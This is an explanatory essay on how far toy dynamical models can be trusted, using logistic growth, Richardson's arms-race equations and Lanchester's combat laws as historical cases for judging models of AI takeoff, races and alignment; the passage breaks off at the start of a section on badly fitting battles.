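# What history says about trusting toy dynamical models of AI alignment and takeoff

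## What toy dynamical models are and what trusting one means

A dynamical model is a set of equations for how quantities change over time. A toy dynamical model has only a few equations, chosen to capture a mechanism and leave out most of the detail. Biologists and physicists use these models routinely, and for about a century people have also applied them to arms races, battles and the world economy. In recent years people have used them to ask how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) will advance, whether rival developers can agree to slow down, and whether AI systems will keep pursuing what people intend. Most of the AI arguments concern events that have not happened yet, but the older models have had time to succeed or fail, and their record can guide what readers ask of the new ones.

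### Growth with and without a ceiling

Take a quantity x that equals 1 today and grows at 10% a year. A differential equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes in terms of its present value, and here it is

dx/dt = 0.1x

The left side is the rate of change. Modellers call x a state variable, a quantity whose path the model follows. The 0.1 is a parameter, a number that stays fixed during a run and that somebody has to measure, fit or assume. The solution is x = e^(0.1t), which is exponential growth. (Growth compounds continuously here, so x is 1.105 after a year and not 1.10.)

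Few things grow like that for long. To put a ceiling of 1,000 on x, multiply the growth by a term that shrinks as x rises:

dx/dt = 0.1x(1 − x/1000)

The bracket is nearly 1 while x is small, one half when x reaches 500, and zero at 1,000. The result is an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve.

An equilibrium is a value at which change stops, and the logistic equation has two, at 0 and at 1,000. The one at 1,000 is stable, because x grows back if it falls to 990 and shrinks back if it rises to 1,010. Zero is unstable, because even the smallest positive amount grows away from it. The exponential equation has only the unstable equilibrium at zero, so x never settles.

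| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.39 | 7.34 | 0.6% |
| 40 | 54.6 | 51.8 | 5% |
| 70 | 1,097 | 523 | 52% |
| 100 | 22,026 | 957 | 96% |

The curves differ by less than 1% after 20 years and by about half after 70. The shortfall is always close to the share of the ceiling that x has already reached, so the ceiling is hard to detect while x is far below it. With measurement errors of 5%, an observer would need about 40 years of data to notice that there was a ceiling, and longer to estimate where it was. A ceiling of 10,000, for example, gives 7.38 at year 20, which is within 1% of both curves. This is an identification problem, in which different mechanisms predict the same data. Anyone who forecasts 1,097 for year 70 from 20 years of observations is assuming that there is no ceiling, since the observations fit the curve that reaches 523 equally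 well.

With two state variables the behaviour gets richer. In the predator-prey model of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, from early in the 20th century, prey x and predators y follow

dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − dy

In a simple predator-prey model, prey multiply on their own but die when they meet predators, which need prey to survive and multiply. Predators increase until they run short of food and crash, the prey recover, and the cycle repeats. As American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) points out, two equations and four parameters are enough to explain the rise and fall of wolves and moose. Feedback like this is the main reason for writing equations down, since people are bad at following a loop through several rounds by intuition. Most of the AI models are also about feedback.

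### Four kinds of trust

People speak of trusting a model as if that were one thing. It is at least four, and they need different evidence.

A dated forecast requires the most trust in a model, because the date depends on the form of the equation and every number in it. In the example, x reaches 900 in year 91 with the ceiling and in year 68 without it. With the ceiling, lowering the growth rate from 10% to 9% moves the date from year 91 to year 101.

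A model can be right about the direction of an effect, or about a threshold, even when much about the system is unknown. Suppose something removes a fixed share of x every year, as fishing removes fish. If the share is below 10%, x persists, and if it is above 10%, x dies out. This is true whether the ceiling is 1,000, 10,000, or nonexistent, so someone with no idea where the ceiling lies could reasonably trust the threshold and ignore the dates. The threshold does depend on the assumption that x's growth rate is highest when x is small, which fails for fish that cannot find mates when they are scarce.

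A model can fit data without explaining it. The logistic equation describes equally well the growth of yeast that is running out of sugar and the spread of a rumour that is running out of new listeners. A good fit shows that growth slowed as it approached a limit, but not what set the limit. Anyone who wants to intervene needs to know this, because adding sugar would help the yeast grow but wouldn't help the rumour spread.

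Last, a model can check whether a person's assumptions are consistent. For example, the equation shows without any data that 10% growth, a ceiling of 1,000 and a value of 900 by year 70 cannot all be true. This is the most modest and safest use of a model, but it does not show which of the three assumptions to give up.

### How modellers test a model

Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that it reproduces known data or a chosen target. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, describe the usual case in groundwater modelling. The modeller knows the water levels fairly well but the properties of the rock poorly, and produces a fit by adjusting the rock properties in the model until the computed levels match the observed ones.

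An out-of-sample test compares the model with data that nobody used to build or calibrate it. Some hydrologists split their data, calibrating on one part and testing on the other. Oreskes and colleagues object that the test usually goes badly and the modeller then adjusts the parameters again, so the second part becomes calibration data too. They call the result "forced empirical adequacy". What the modeller did after the comparison therefore matters, as well as how close the match was.

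New data test a model only where rival models would have predicted something different, so even an honest split between fitting and test data can be uninformative. The exponential curve, fitted to years 0 to 10 of the logistic data, predicts years 11 to 20 to within about 1%, even though the logistic curve has a ceiling and the exponential doesn't.

A sensitivity analysis changes the parameters or the equations to see how much the result moves. In the small one above, which compared dates and thresholds, the ceiling moved the date by 23 years but left the threshold unchanged. Varying only the parameters is easy to automate, but some results require a different equation. The exponential equation, for example, doesn't level off at any positive growth rate.

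A baseline forecast is a simple rule, such as "the recent trend continues", that a model must beat to show it adds something. Over the first twenty years, a straight line drawn on logarithmic paper matches the logistic equation to within 1%, so a modeller who forecast those years accurately with the logistic would deserve no extra credit for including a ceiling.

### When validation is possible at all

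Some situations defeat even a careful tester. Hodges and Dewar, in *Is it you or your model talking?*, a 1992 report from the US research organisation RAND, asked what has to be true of a situation before anyone can validate a model of it, in the sense of measuring its accuracy against the world. They gave four conditions:

1. People can observe and measure the situation.
2. Its causal structure stays constant over time.
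3. It also stays constant when conditions that the model leaves out vary.
4. People can collect ample data for testing predictions.

A ball rolling down a ramp meets all four conditions. *The Case for Repeatable Analysis with Energy Economy Optimization Models* (DeCarolis, Hunter and Sreepathi, 2020) applied them to the large models that governments use to plan energy systems decades ahead, and concluded that these models meet only the one requiring ample data. A thirty-year projection takes thirty years to check, and by then it is no use for planning. National priorities and technologies shift, which changes the causal structure. Wars, breakthroughs and changes of political mood also affect the outcome, and the models include none of them. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) had already found both kinds of constancy missing in a review of past long-term energy forecasts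 for the United States.

The objection that long-range forecasts take too long to check seems the weakest of these. The wait is a real problem for planners, but anyone can now score a thirty-year forecast made in 1990. It is a more serious problem if the system's structure doesn't stay constant, because past scores then become a less reliable guide. A model that did well before the structure changed may do badly afterward.

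In a companion paper a year earlier, *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, Hodges (1991) considered what such a model is good for. He calls a model "bad" if data contradict it, if it is grossly implausible in some respect, or if it is simply conjecture, and he admits that the word is meant to sting. His main example is combat simulation, where he thinks most models will never be adequately validated. He allows a bad model six uses: helping with bookkeeping, running inside an automatic system that people judge by its results, supporting an argument a fortiori, aiding thinking, illustrating an idea that someone wants to sell, and training people.

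The a fortiori argument is the most interesting here because it draws a conclusion about the world from a model known to be wrong. A colleague of Hodges defended a combat simulation called JANUS in this way. In JANUS a new weapon works as advertised and nothing goes wrong by accident, so exotic weapons do better in it than they would in battle. The army can therefore reject a weapon that does poorly in JANUS, but it learns nothing about whether to buy one that does well. The argument requires knowing which way the model errs. Similarly, if a toy model of AI progress left out every bottleneck and still predicted slow progress, that could be evidence that progress will be slow, but a prediction of fast progress would not be evidence that it will be fast. Hodges adds that these arguments get harder to make as models grow, because more unknown parameters need to be bounded in the right direction,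 which is a point in favour of toy models.

Hodges is more critical of using a bad model for "insight". In his view, such a model gives insight only into its own assertions, and its user learns about the world only by going out and checking. He thinks it legitimate to build a model purely to organise what people believe, but he has yet to see a policy model built without some intent to influence decisions. Once people draw advice from a model, it can no longer be defended as just a way to organise beliefs.

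### Why a good fit is never proof

Oreskes and colleagues argue more broadly that models of nature cannot be verified, meaning shown to be true. Verification is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where every component is independently known to be correct. Models of nature are not closed because their parameters come from incomplete measurements, their averages lose detail, and the data themselves rest on inferences. A prediction therefore tests the main hypothesis together with many auxiliary ones, and if it fails, there is often no simple way to know which was wrong. Even if it succeeds, a different model might have produced the same output, or two errors might have cancelled out.

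Concluding that a model is right because its predictions match observations is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. For example, if a person promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains, finding them at home working does not show that it is raining. Matches can still confirm a model in the sense of making it more probable, and more numerous and varied matches confirm it more, but confirmation is always partial.

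The argument is logically hard to fault, but it applies equally to every scientific hypothesis, as Oreskes and colleagues accept, so it cannot help a reader tell a good model from a poor one. The conditions of Hodges and Dewar are more useful for that, and so is some evidence that Oreskes and colleagues leave to a note. Hydrologists had checked the predictions of groundwater models, some of which had matched past data well, against what later happened. A review of five such studies found that none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Either the modeller had misconceived the system or it had changed in a way nobody foresaw, and several of the models relied on records too short to show the range of conditions that could occur. Five studies is a small sample, but these were physical systems with measured data, and arms races and AI laboratories are unlikely to be easier to predict.

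The argument did change the vocabulary. The National Academies' *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) called it persuasive and preferred "evaluation" to "validation". There is a further reason not to ask whether toy models are true. Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models* observes that the builders of idealised models are not trying to represent their subject truthfully, so a theory of how evidence confirms truths is a poor guide to judging them. Toy models are false by design, but we can ask whether one is good enough for the way someone is using it.

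### The AI models and five checks

That question now arises for three kinds of toy model of AI. Takeoff models describe how fast AI capability grows once AI systems do much of the research that improves them. Models of races and agreements describe how rival companies or states respond to one another's speed and caution, and when a deal to slow down would hold. Models of change in alignment describe whether AI systems move closer to or further from what their developers or users intend, for instance as each system helps build its successor.

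All three have trouble with constancy of structure. The problem is most obvious in takeoff models, because they describe a change in who does the research. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that the influential models in this area lack independent validation and that the field has no stock of resolved forecasts to calibrate against. They want outsiders to challenge the core assumptions, run open sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes as they come in.

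Five checks put that into practice. A dated forecast needs to pass all five, but a threshold can be trusted without a scored forecast if its assumptions are sound. Each check has a historical case that illustrates it well.

1. What the variables measure. "Capability" and "hostility" are only words until someone names the number that stands for them, a difficulty that Lewis Fry Richardson met in his equations for arms races.
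2. Whether the fit survives new data. Frederick Lanchester's equations of combat have had many battles to fit, and a fit to one battle may not carry over to the next.
3. Which assumptions produce the result. The collapse in *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study of the world economy, came out of a computer, but people had chosen what went in.
4. Where the equation stops holding. One population forecast had a finite-time singularity, a date at which the solution becomes infinite, and the date was in 2026.
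5. How its forecasts scored against what happened and against a simple baseline. Climate and epidemic modellers have made enough forecasts in public for others to keep score.

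## Checking what the variables measure: Richardson's arms race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), an English physicist, meteorologist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. He published a first version in 1919, and the equations reached a wide audience through *Arms and Insecurity*, published in 1960, after his death. He was careful about measurement. When he studied whether a long common border makes war more likely, he checked the data and found that neighbours reported different lengths for the same border because they measured it at different scales. But Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that the variables in the arms race equations had no unambiguous meaning, whereas in fluid dynamics Richardson knew exactly what each variable was and how to measure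 it.

### The equations

Two countries, A and B, have arms x and y. Richardson wrote

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The first equation describes how A's arms change. The term ky is A's reaction to B's arms, and Richardson called k a defence coefficient. The term −ax is fatigue, the slowing of further arming because A's existing arms take money and effort. The constant g is grievance, a complaint against B that doesn't depend on the present level of arms. It can be negative if A is content. The second equation describes B in the same way, with its own coefficients l, b and h.

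If neither side has arms or grievances, neither starts arming. If there are grievances, disarmament doesn't last, because at x = 0 and y = 0 the equations give dx/dt = g and dy/dt = h, and both sides start arming again.

An equilibrium requires both rates of change to be zero. Solving the two equations gives

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl)

If A adds one unit of arms at equilibrium, B's arms rise by l/b, where the extra fatigue balances the extra provocation. A responds to each unit of that rise with k/a units of its own, so the original unit comes back as kl/(ab) units. The equilibrium is stable if kl is smaller than ab, because each round is then smaller than the last and the disturbance dies out. If kl is larger, each round is bigger than the last and the equilibrium is unstable.

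The algebra agrees. Let X be the distance of x from its equilibrium. Eliminating y leaves

d²X/dt² + (a + b)dX/dt + (ab − kl)X = 0

which has solutions of the form e^(λt), where λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. Both roots are real, they add up to −(a + b), and their product is ab − kl. When ab is greater than kl, both roots must be negative and X shrinks to zero. When ab is less than kl, one root is positive and X grows exponentially. The grievances g and h do not enter the condition at all. They affect where the equilibrium is, but not whether the countries return to it.

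If the two countries are identical and start from zero, with a = b = 2 and g = h = 1, then x and y stay equal and the equations reduce to dx/dt = (k − 2)x + 1.

| Year | k = l = 1 | k = l = 2 | k = l = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 1 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 2 | 6.39 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 19.1 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 5 | 147 |

Arms settle at 1 when k and l are 1, grow linearly at the threshold of 2, and grow exponentially when k and l are 3. A "stable" rivalry in this model can still be very heavily armed, because just below the threshold arms settle at high levels, reaching 10 when k and l are 1.9 and 100 when they are 1.99.

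Countries with no complaint against each other can also race. If k and l are 3 but g and h are −1, the equilibrium is at x = y = 1 and it is unstable. Two such countries that begin at 0.9 disarm, and two that begin at 1.1 arm without limit. Richardson drew the moral that much of what people blame as aggressive intention "is really only defensiveness", a remark that the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* connect with this case.

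These results depend on the form of the equations as well as on the numbers. Suppose A reacts to the gap between B's arms and its own, so that ky becomes k(y − x), and B does likewise. A's own arms now slow its buildup through reassurance as well as fatigue. The stability condition becomes (a + k)(b + l) > kl, which always holds, so no runaway race can occur. Richardson considered this version and rejected it because arms races do happen. That is a fair reason to prefer the first version, but since he chose it partly because it could produce a race, its ability to produce one is not evidence that it is right.

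Adding countries can also make the model unstable. For example, three identical countries might each have a fatigue coefficient of 3 and a reaction coefficient of 2 to each rival. Any two of them alone would settle at stable arms levels, because each country's fatigue of 3 exceeds its reaction of 2. With all three, each country faces two rivals, so its combined reaction of 4 exceeds its fatigue of 3 and arms levels no longer settle.

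### Richardson's test on the years before 1914

To test the equations, Richardson had to say what x measured. In a letter to *Nature* in 1935 he had described it as a country's preparedness for war. Three years later, in *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, he redefined it as "threats minus co-operation", because hostile nations also trade, travel and write to each other. The new definition also gave negative values of x a meaning. In the runaway case above, with k and l at 3 and g and h at 1, the equilibrium is at −1, which would be impossible for a stock of weapons but now meant that a country co-operated more than it threatened. In practice Richardson measured x as a side's defence budget minus its exports to the other side, both in pounds.

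He treated France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. Their defence budgets, in millions of pounds, were:

| Year | France | Russia | Germany | Austria-Hungary | Total | Rise on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 48.6 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 20.8 | 199.2 | |
| 1910 | 50.9 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 23.4 | 204.8 | 5.6 |
| 1911 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 62.5 | 24.6 | 214.9 | 10.1 |
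| 1912 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 25.5 | 238.7 | 23.8 |
| 1913 | 74.7 | 92.0 | 95.4 | 26.9 | 289.0 | 50.3 |

The alliances were of similar size, so he assumed that they had the same defence coefficient (k = l) and the same fatigue (a = b). He also assumed that trade between them was constant. Adding the two equations then gives

d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + g + h

If this is right, a graph of the yearly rise in total spending against the average total for the two years should be a straight line with slope k − a. Five annual totals give only four points, and all four lie within £1 million of a line with a slope of about 0.73 per year. Richardson called it a "marvelously good fit".

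The line reaches zero, meaning no rise in spending, at a total of about £195 million. Richardson interpreted this as the defence spending that goodwill between the alliances would just have offset. Actual spending in 1909 was slightly higher, at £199 million, and the slope was positive, so the balance was unstable and an arms race began. He later suggested that slightly less arming at the start might have prevented the war.

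The fit also does better than one might expect on the next check, predicting new data. A line drawn through the first three points would have given a total of about £290 million for 1913, and the actual figure was £289 million. Extending the previous year's growth rate would have given only £265 million. This is only one successful forecast, but it beat a simple baseline.

### Other explanations of the same line

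It is less clear what the success supports. Subtracting £195 million from each year's total leaves roughly £4, 10, 20, 44 and 94 million. These remainders about double every year, and any total made up of a fixed amount plus a part that doubles every year will produce Richardson's line.

Richardson's summed equation contains only the difference k − a, which is about 0.73 in the data. That could mean k = 1 and a = 0.27, with each alliance reacting strongly to the other. It could also mean k = 0 and a = −0.73, with neither alliance reacting to the other and each one's spending driving its own growth, for example because a growing arms industry lobbies for more orders. Richardson ruled out the second reading by assuming that a was positive, but nothing in the totals rules it out. Both readings fit the four data points equally well and give the same forecast for 1913. More years of totals would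 not solve this identification problem.

Wagner, Perkins and Taagepera (1975), in *Complete Solution to Richardson's Arms Race Equations*, noted that researchers usually tested only the equation for the sum x + y and ignored the matching one for the difference x − y. They solved both and found that self-driven growth also explains Richardson's data. Smith adds that both sides could have been responding to a third country. If A and B both arm against C, their budgets rise together even if neither reacts to the other.

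The difference is worth looking at because it separates k from a. Under Richardson's assumptions,

d(x − y)/dt = −(k + a)(x − y) + g − h

If the alliances react to each other, the gap between their spending should approach a fixed value. If each grows by itself at the same rate, the gap should keep moving away from a fixed value. In both cases, the gap should move in only one direction. In Richardson's own table, it widened from £31 million in 1909 to £51 million in 1912, then shrank to £44 million in 1913. Neither version with equal coefficients can produce that change, so the assumption that the alliances were alike seems to be wrong, even though it looks harmless when their spending is added together.

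The national figures raise a similar doubt, which can't be seen in the total. German spending was lower in 1911 than in 1909, although combined French and Russian spending had risen by £12.5 million. Germany then accounted for more than half of the final year's rise. Perhaps it reacted late, or perhaps something changed at home in 1912.

The £195 million is hard to interpret for the same reason as the slope. In the equation it is the trade between the alliances minus (g + h)/(k − a), so trade and grievances cannot be separated using this number alone. Trade was also growing before the war rather than constant. Richardson's suggestion that the race was narrowly avoidable depends on 1909 spending exceeding this figure by 2%, which seems a small margin to rely on when the budgets were converted from four national accounts.

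He could have dropped the assumption of equal coefficients and fitted each side separately, but he would then have had to estimate three unknown numbers in each equation from four observations. A good fit means little with so few observations. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, points out that with six observations and four explanatory variables, a model has to account for more than 99% of the variation before its fit is statistically significant at the 5% level. Arms races are often short, so researchers frequently can't test more realistic models with more variables.

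### Later tests

Researchers with longer series and better statistics had mixed results, mostly poor for the original equations. In *Arms Races*, Hamblin, Hout and colleagues (1977) compared Richardson's model with a rival on data from seven races. In the rival model, which they based on experiments on perception, the follower's arms grow as an exponential function of the leader's, and the leader's grow as a power of the follower's previous effort. They judged the models on fit, simplicity, the plausibility of the estimated parameters, and predictions of whether each race would end in war or an armed truce. The rival generally did better. But both models assume that the countries are reacting to each other, so comparing the models does little to test that assumption.

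Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, tested that assumption directly on twelve pairs of countries commonly described as being in arms races. They used what is now usually called a Granger causality test, which checks whether one country's past spending helps to predict the other's, after allowing for the other's own past spending. This is a demanding baseline, because military budgets change slowly and last year's figure predicts this year's very well. In most of the twelve cases, the two countries' spending was independent. In the rest, spending was somewhat interdependent, but not in the form Richardson's equations describe. Of the later results, this seems the most damaging to the equations, since these pairs looked the most like arms races.

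Failing to find a reaction does not prove that there wasn't one, because budgets may be too crude a measure to reveal it and the statistical methods are biased. Rattinger describes a bias that arises when shocks linger, as a war scare might affect two or three budgets in a row. If a share c of each year's arms and a share r of each shock carry over to the next year, the standard method, given a very long series, estimates the arms carry-over as (c + r)/(1 + cr) instead of c. When both shares are 0.5, the estimate is 0.8. Richardson's fatigue, the share of arms that does not carry over, would then appear to be 0.2 instead of 0.5, and a stable rivalry could look like a runaway one. Having only a handful of observations biases the estimate in the other direction, at least for a stable series, so it is hard to know whether a short study's estimate is too high or too low.

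India and Pakistan were for some time the best case for the equations. Their military spending in constant dollars from 1962 to 1997 showed more evidence of a stable pattern of action and reaction than researchers had found elsewhere. The pattern seems to have broken down after 1997, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. That might be because the two governments began to react differently, or because a budget is a worse measure of threat once the threat includes nuclear warheads. In either case, 35 years of reasonable fit did not ensure that the model would keep fitting. Dunne and Smith, in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, argue that the parameters of an arms race are generally unlikely to stay constant, and find that the evidence largely supports this. Hodges and Dewar held that a model can be validated only if the structure of what it describes stays constant.

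Others have applied the equations to hostility instead of weapons. The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed in 1962 that x and y could stand for how aggressive each side feels. Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, in *A critique of the Richardson equations*, tested this version on the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea and about three years on either side of it. They used a database of news events that scores each action from −10 to 10 for how hostile or co-operative it was. They measured escalation by the daily total of these scores, and accumulated hostility by the running sum of those totals.

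Richardson's equations assume that hostility falls back towards a normal level, so a side's accumulated hostility should help to predict its own next steps. Beckmann and colleagues found no such effect before, during or after the war, but they did find that each side's accumulated hostility helped to predict the other side's escalation. In Richardson's notation, they found evidence for ky but none for −ax. Taken literally, this would make ab zero and every rivalry explosive. Beckmann and colleagues concluded that the data were inconsistent with the model.

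Beckmann and colleagues do not extend this criticism to arms races proper, and they admit that the event scores may be a poor measure of aggression. The running sum has no natural starting point, so they set it to zero at an arbitrary date, and old events count as much as recent ones. The fighting came in three bursts around major campaigns, and the rainy season hampered motorised troops. Smooth equations don't account for the bursts or the season.

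### How much a researcher can choose

All these tests required choices that Richardson's equations do not specify, and Smith lists many of them. Arms could mean military spending, its logarithm, its share of national income, or a count of warheads. The researcher also has to choose how many years a reaction takes, which period to study, what else to control for, and which estimation method to use.

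These choices can determine whether a country appears to be arming or disarming. If its economy grows by 8% a year and its military budget by 5%, it is arming as measured by total spending but disarming as measured by share of national income. If a country's currency loses a fifth of its value against the dollar, an unchanged military budget falls by a fifth in dollars, and a rival that kept its own budget steady will seem to have ignored a large cut. Spending is also only an input, and two countries can spend the same amount and get very different armies.

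Suppose a researcher considers three measures of arms, two exchange rates, three time lags, two periods and two sets of controls. That makes 72 versions of the test. If the rivals are not reacting to each other, three or four versions on average will still show a reaction at the 5% significance level. A researcher who expects to find an arms race can keep trying versions until one shows it, and may do so in good faith, since each choice is defensible by itself. The model's defenders can likewise explain away a failed test by blaming the choice of exchange rate.

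Like the variables, the parameters have several possible meanings. Richardson thought of *a* as fatigue, but Smith notes that it could equally be the speed at which a country moves towards the level of arms it wants, or bureaucratic inertia. The equation is the same in each case, but an estimate of 0.3 might be sensible for one meaning and absurd for another. Someone who hoped to slow a race by raising *a* would need to know which meaning was correct.

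A researcher can give up much of this freedom by fixing the measure, the lag and the period before looking at the result. Reporting all the versions instead of only the best one also helps. Even when researchers searched widely, they often seem to have found little. *Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan* (2008) notes that researchers had tried various specifications and data sets without finding much support for a clear-cut arms race between rivals.

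### Whether arms races lead to war

Richardson's equations could describe arms races perfectly and still be wrong about war, because they have arms growing to infinity but don't include a decision to fight. One critic told Richardson that infinite spending would more naturally mean bankruptcy than war. He replied that no state had been known to go bankrupt from an arms race, but this doesn't explain when a war should start. His own reading of historians also gave little support for a link between arms races and war, since they mentioned arms races for only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

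Political scientists have approached the question by taking a list of disputes between states, noting which ones followed an arms race, and counting how many became wars. Michael Wallace published a striking result in 1979, Paul Diehl challenged it in 1983, and Susan Sample compared several measures and data sets in 1997. The last row gives one of Sample's comparisons, which used Diehl's measure of an arms race.

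| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Much of the drop from 82% to 23% is due to measurement. Wallace never published the index of arms races, and others could not reproduce it. It may have counted cases in which only one side was arming. Most of the support for Wallace's result also came from the world wars, because Wallace counted each pair of warring countries as a separate case, even though Germany's wars with France and with Russia in 1914, for example, were hardly independent. In Diehl's version, the remaining difference, 23% against 12%, was small enough to be due to chance.

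Sample's result is probably the fairest summary of the three. Disputes that followed an arms race were about three times as likely as others to become wars, a difference too large to attribute to chance, but nearly three-quarters of them did not become wars. The comparison also doesn't show the cause. Arms races might provoke wars by frightening people, or states might arm because they already expect to fight. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample by asking for tests that could tell whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Such tests need a theory of how a race turns into a war, which data on more disputes would not provide.

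Richardson had been cautious about such counts. In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951), he wrote that there had been only three great arms races, too few for statistics to give reliable conclusions. Two had ended in war, and the third was still going on. He turned to people's motives instead, and added a term for submissiveness, since arms can intimidate an enemy as well as provoke one.

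### What the equations were good for

The best defence of the equations is that they gave people specific claims to dispute. Smith compares them to supply and demand curves, which economists use to organise their thinking about markets without supposing that any real market follows them exactly. Once someone has written down ky, it is natural to ask whether countries react to each other, how quickly, to what, and what would make them stop. Much of the research on other causes of arming, such as domestic interest groups, began as an attempt to show that Richardson was wrong. The stability condition is useful in the same way, because it shows that two frightened countries can ruin themselves without either wanting to attack, provided that they react to the level of each other's arms and that their reactions outweigh their fatigue. We can't tell from the equations alone whether a particular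 pair of countries meets those conditions.

Richardson did not claim much more than this. He said that the equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think", and in 1951 he called the treatment of large groups as deterministic "a caricature". This makes the model a kind of warning, which can be useful even if people heed it and the race never happens. It also makes the model very hard to refute, because if two countries don't race, they may have stopped to think. Anyone who uses the equations to make a forecast, or applies them to a race between AI developers, has to say in advance how to tell whether the participants have stopped to think.

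Richardson's other work on war has held up better. He collected figures on deadly conflicts and found that their sizes follow a power law, with many small conflicts and a few enormous ones. He also found that their frequency fits a Poisson distribution, as it would if conflicts happened at random at a constant average rate. Other researchers have widely replicated both results, which were easier to test than the arms race equations because Richardson had specified what to count.

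## Testing a fitted equation on new data: Lanchester's equations of combat

Battles are easier to measure than hostility, because armies count their casualties every day. In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), the English engineer Frederick Lanchester described combat with two pairs of equations, the square law and the linear law. M. Osipov had published a similar theory in Russia a year earlier. Analysts have since fitted the equations to several battles, so we can test whether an equation that fits one battle also fits the next.

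### The square law and the linear law

Let x and y be the numbers of soldiers still fighting on two sides. Under the square law, each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of its enemies:

dx/dt = −ay

dy/dt = −bx

Here a is the number of x's soldiers that one y soldier puts out of action per day, and b is the same for the other side. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves bx dx = ay dy. Integrating gives

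bx² − ay² = constant

so a side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. Suppose 1,000 troops fight 800 equally effective troops until one side has nobody left. With a = b, the quantity x² − y² stays at 1,000² − 800² = 360,000. When y reaches zero, x is the square root of 360,000, and the larger side has 600 survivors.

Under the linear law, losses are proportional to the product of the two sides' numbers:

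dx/dt = −axy

dy/dt = −bxy

Dividing now gives dx/dy = a/b, so bx − ay is constant. In the same battle x − y stays at 200, and the larger side ends with only 200 survivors. (Strictly, the smaller side approaches zero without reaching it.)

The square law assumes that every soldier can see the enemy, take aim, and switch to a new target as soon as the old one falls, so extra soldiers are never idle. The linear law suits a series of duels, which is how Lanchester pictured ancient warfare. It also suits fire into an area where the enemy's exact position is unknown, because the number of hits then depends on both the number of shooters and the number of targets in the area. Both laws assume that effectiveness stays constant and that nobody retreats or surrenders.

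Lanchester was mainly interested in the advantage of concentrating forces. If the 800 arrive in two successive groups of 400, the square law leaves the larger side with 825 survivors instead of 600. Under the linear law, splitting the force makes no difference, and the larger side still ends with 200.

The result of a single battle can't show which law applied. If 600 of the 1,000 survive, the square law fits if both sides' soldiers were equally effective, but the linear law fits just as well if the larger side's soldiers were twice as effective. Richardson's budget totals had the same identification problem. Daily figures are much more useful, but older records usually give only the numbers at the start and end, so analysts had to compare many battles and assume that everything except numbers was equal. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) calls this an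 "astounding assumption".

### The fit to Iwo Jima

*A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (Engel, 1954) used data from one battle, the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945. US records gave the number of troops put ashore and the casualties for each day. For the Japanese, Engel knew only that about 21,500 soldiers were there at the start, that none arrived or left, and that practically none remained at the end.

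*Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima* (Stymfal, 2022) retraces Engel's calculation. Engel divided total Japanese losses by the sum of the daily US troop numbers over 36 days, which gave 0.0106 Japanese losses per US soldier per day. Engel put that figure into the square law to compute the number of Japanese troops on each day, then divided US casualties by the sum of those numbers over the period up to the official end of the battle. This gave 0.0544 US casualties per Japanese soldier per day. By these figures, a Japanese soldier was about five times as effective as an American one, which is believable for defenders in caves and concrete bunkers.

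The computed curve of US troop numbers lay close to the real one. Engel judged this by eye, but Stymfal calculated an R² of 0.994, where 1 would mean that the model accounts for all the variation in the data. Stymfal then fitted the other laws to the same data, including a "logarithmic law", in which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers, as they might if most losses came from disease.

| Law | A side's losses depend on | R² |
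|---|---|---|
| Square | Enemy numbers | 0.994 |
| Logarithmic | Its own numbers | 0.941 |
| Linear | Both | 0.903 |

An R² of 0.9 is easy to reach on this data. A baseline in which the Americans lose the same 580 troops every day scores about 0.91, slightly better than the linear law. Much of the variation in US numbers comes from the landing of 19,000 reinforcements, which the modeller enters by hand. The square law clearly beats the baseline, because US losses fell as the Japanese force shrank. But Stymfal found that a wide range of laws between the linear and the square scored above 0.99, and attributed this to the missing Japanese figures. Without those figures, a model can give the Japanese force almost any path that starts at 21,500 and ends near zero.

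The result doesn't seem to be an accident of Engel's data. Samz (1972), in *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"*, used revised figures for the landings and again found a close fit. But the battle was of a kind that Stymfal calls extremely rare. The Japanese fought to the death in fixed positions, neither side switched between attack and defence, and the fighting was continuous.

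The fit was also not a forecast, because Engel's figure of 0.0106 could not be calculated until the battle was over and its length and the total Japanese losses were known. Engel did not claim to have settled the matter, and wrote that such analyses become more valuable when people repeat them often enough to draw general conclusions.

### Battles that fitted badly

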